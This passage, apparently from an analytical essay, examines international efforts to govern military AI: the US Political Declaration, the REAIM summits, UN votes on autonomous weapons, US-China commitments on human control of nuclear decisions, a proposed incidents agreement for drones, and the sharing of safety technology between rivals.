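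They also report that some British policymakers fear a "kill switch" in the American technology that Britain depends on. The US government has the same fear about its own suppliers. Britain's dependence gives the United States influence over British practice, but that influence could as easily make Britain hastier as more careful. If British forces buy American software that the Pentagon has tested for only a few weeks, Britain will have to do its own tests or accept the American standard.

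European law adds little because the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use would therefore be relying on its contract, as Constantin points out. Britain isn't bound by the act.

### The Political Declaration and three summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it say they will give senior officials oversight of the most consequential uses, carry out legal reviews, train users to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to switch off those that behave unexpectedly. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, most of them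 American allies and partners.

The declaration is the best evidence that American rules spread, because dozens of governments endorsed wording that began in a Pentagon directive about a decade earlier. But nobody checks whether they follow it, so a state can endorse the declaration without spending anything on testing. The first version also said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

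An older obligation suggests that states' treaty commitments can be a poor guide to their conduct. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. More than 170 states have joined, but only a small minority are publicly known to have a standing procedure for these checks. The United States never joined, yet it has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

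The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including China's, endorsed a short call to action. Israel attended but did not sign. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a set of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

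Support therefore fell from about 64% of those attending to 41%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each text required more detail than the last and governments sometimes sign later. Even so, America, the country with the largest lead, was unwilling in 2026 to sign principles that France and Britain accepted, which is a problem for the idea of steering by example. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but doesn't want them to hold it back against rivals.

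China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. But two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden on a narrower sentence about human control. China's reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the blueprint's wider wording, to other parts of the blueprint, or to joining a text that American allies had drafted. The last reason would fit Dong's view that states compete to define AI's risks.

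### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The Assembly expressed concern about these weapons and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for the resolution and Russia voted against it. In December 2025 the Assembly passed another resolution by 164 votes to 6. This time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi.

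| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
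| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia has been the most consistent, saying that existing law is enough and opposing a new treaty. The American change of vote coincided with a change of president. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Neither government's technological position had shifted much in two years, so the size of the American lead can't explain the changed vote.

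China appears more open to limits than Russia, but its proposals would restrict very little. A 2022 Chinese paper distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it defined as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their mission, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in killing and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On a strict reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, so a drone that chose its own victims but did not keep learning after launch would be acceptable. A treaty with that definition would allow China to keep every drone it has displayed in its parades.

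The more detailed talks take place in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group has drafted a text that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In September 2025, 42 states said the text was ready to be the basis for treaty negotiations. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so any member, including the United States and Russia, can block an agreement. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could avoid this veto, but the states that build the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

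These votes show governments' diplomatic positions more than their conduct. The resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote yes and keep building the weapons, and many that voted yes have none. Ukraine and its partners are developing autonomous drones while the discussions continue. A better sign that restraint had spread would be a government delaying or cancelling a weapon it could have fielded and citing the rules as its reason. There is no well-documented case of China or Russia doing this because of an American standard. Chinese military writers do worry about losing control of machines, but their caution seems to come from problems in their own army.

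### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Rivals might reduce some risks even if neither leads in military AI. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made such a commitment in 2022, and American officials had asked China and Russia to match it. So China did come to affirm a position the United States already held, but it took two years and direct negotiation.

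The agreement was easy to make because neither country had to give up a known weapon, neither can inspect the other's command system, and it covers only the final decision. Suppose Chinese warning software misidentifies a satellite launch as an attack, and Xi receives a high-confidence warning that he has ten minutes to respond. If he orders retaliation, China has still kept the agreement, because a human made the decision. The danger Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 also came from a warning system. The agreement doesn't cover those systems, though the broader language of the Seoul blueprint would have.

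The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American export restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. AI returned to the agenda around President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In July Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks, and by November the two countries had the hotline for reporting AI incidents that Amodei welcomed. Discussion has also continued outside government, as in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, where an American and a Chinese author consider what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

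A hotline is more useful than a declaration because officials can use it in a crisis, but it only works if the other side answers. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach the right Chinese officials for hours, although the two countries had signed a maritime safety agreement three years earlier. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to treat military contact as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when a warning about a faulty drone would matter most.

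### Rules for encounters between drones

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement. It would be a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of unintended war but stops short of a treaty. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which was made after American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The 1972 agreement required ships to avoid manoeuvres that could cause a collision, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set up regular meetings between the two navies. Neither side had to reduce its fleet or admit that the other was ahead. Dangerous encounters became less common, though they didn't stop.

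Machines make such encounters harder to interpret. If a crewed ship turns sharply towards another, the captains can speak by radio, but if an uncrewed vessel does so, the other captain can't tell whether the turn came from a fault, a programmed rule or an admiral's order. An agreement could require autonomous vessels to signal that nobody is aboard, keep a minimum distance and respond predictably to a challenge. It could also settle what happens when one side captures or destroys the other's machine.

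Two cases suggest why this would help. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate when the drone had no crew. Both crises ended peacefully, but the governments had to improvise, and a different president might have gone ahead with the strike.

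Each side could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement like this by watching its behaviour at sea, without seeing any code. That is a large advantage over a promise to test software properly. But rules about distance and signals would not stop a program from misidentifying a school, and an army at war would ignore them.

### Giving an enemy safer technology

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies whether rivals share safety technology, using American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia over nuclear weapons. Ding argues that sharing depends on the complexity of the technology as well as on political relations. Engineers can explain a simple device in a conversation, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, because much of what they know isn't written down. That contact requires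 more trust because it may reveal how each country's weapons work.

The basic idea behind the electronic locks that Kennedy ordered for weapons in Europe was that a weapon should not work without a code held by a higher authority. Sharing this idea was easy and revealed little, and American officials talked about the locks publicly in the early 1960s, partly so that Moscow would hear. Later safety systems were harder to share because they were built deeper into the warhead, and an engineer who explained them fully might have had to explain the warhead too.

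Laboratories in the United States and Russia cooperated for about two decades after the Soviet collapse, when Russia badly needed the money and the two governments were no longer enemies. Cooperation with China and Pakistan was harder. American and Chinese weapons laboratories developed contacts in the 1990s, but these ended amid allegations of Chinese spying. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan with training and equipment to guard its nuclear sites. Pakistan accepted some of this help but kept Americans away from the weapons, fearing that they would learn where the weapons were or install something that could disable them.

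Military AI has technologies of both kinds. The advice that crews should practise with deliberately wrong recommendations, so that they learn to doubt the machine, could fit on a few pages and reveals nothing about American weapons. A detailed method for finding faults in targeting software, however, might reveal which camouflage fools American systems, and Chinese officers would probably suspect a hidden flaw in any test program the Pentagon gave them.

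Sharing can also make a rival's weapons more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing method would prevent accidents that kill an average of six people a year, but would improve the rival's missiles enough to kill 1,000 more people in a war. If the chance of war is 1% a year, sharing the method would add an average of ten war deaths a year, more than the six deaths it prevents. It would add only five if the chance were 0.5%, so sharing would then save slightly more lives than it took. Methods that prevent accidents without improving accuracy, such as a reliable way to recall a drone, avoid most of this problem, so it makes sense to share those first.

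A state doesn't have to be a democracy, or lead in military AI, to share such things. China could explain to the United States how it keeps a swarm from attacking after losing contact with its operator, and American crews would be safer for knowing it. But the United States has more published information about failures to share, because its auditors and accident investigators have documented so many. Its ability to help in this way depends on continuing to employ people who look for faults and to publish what they find.
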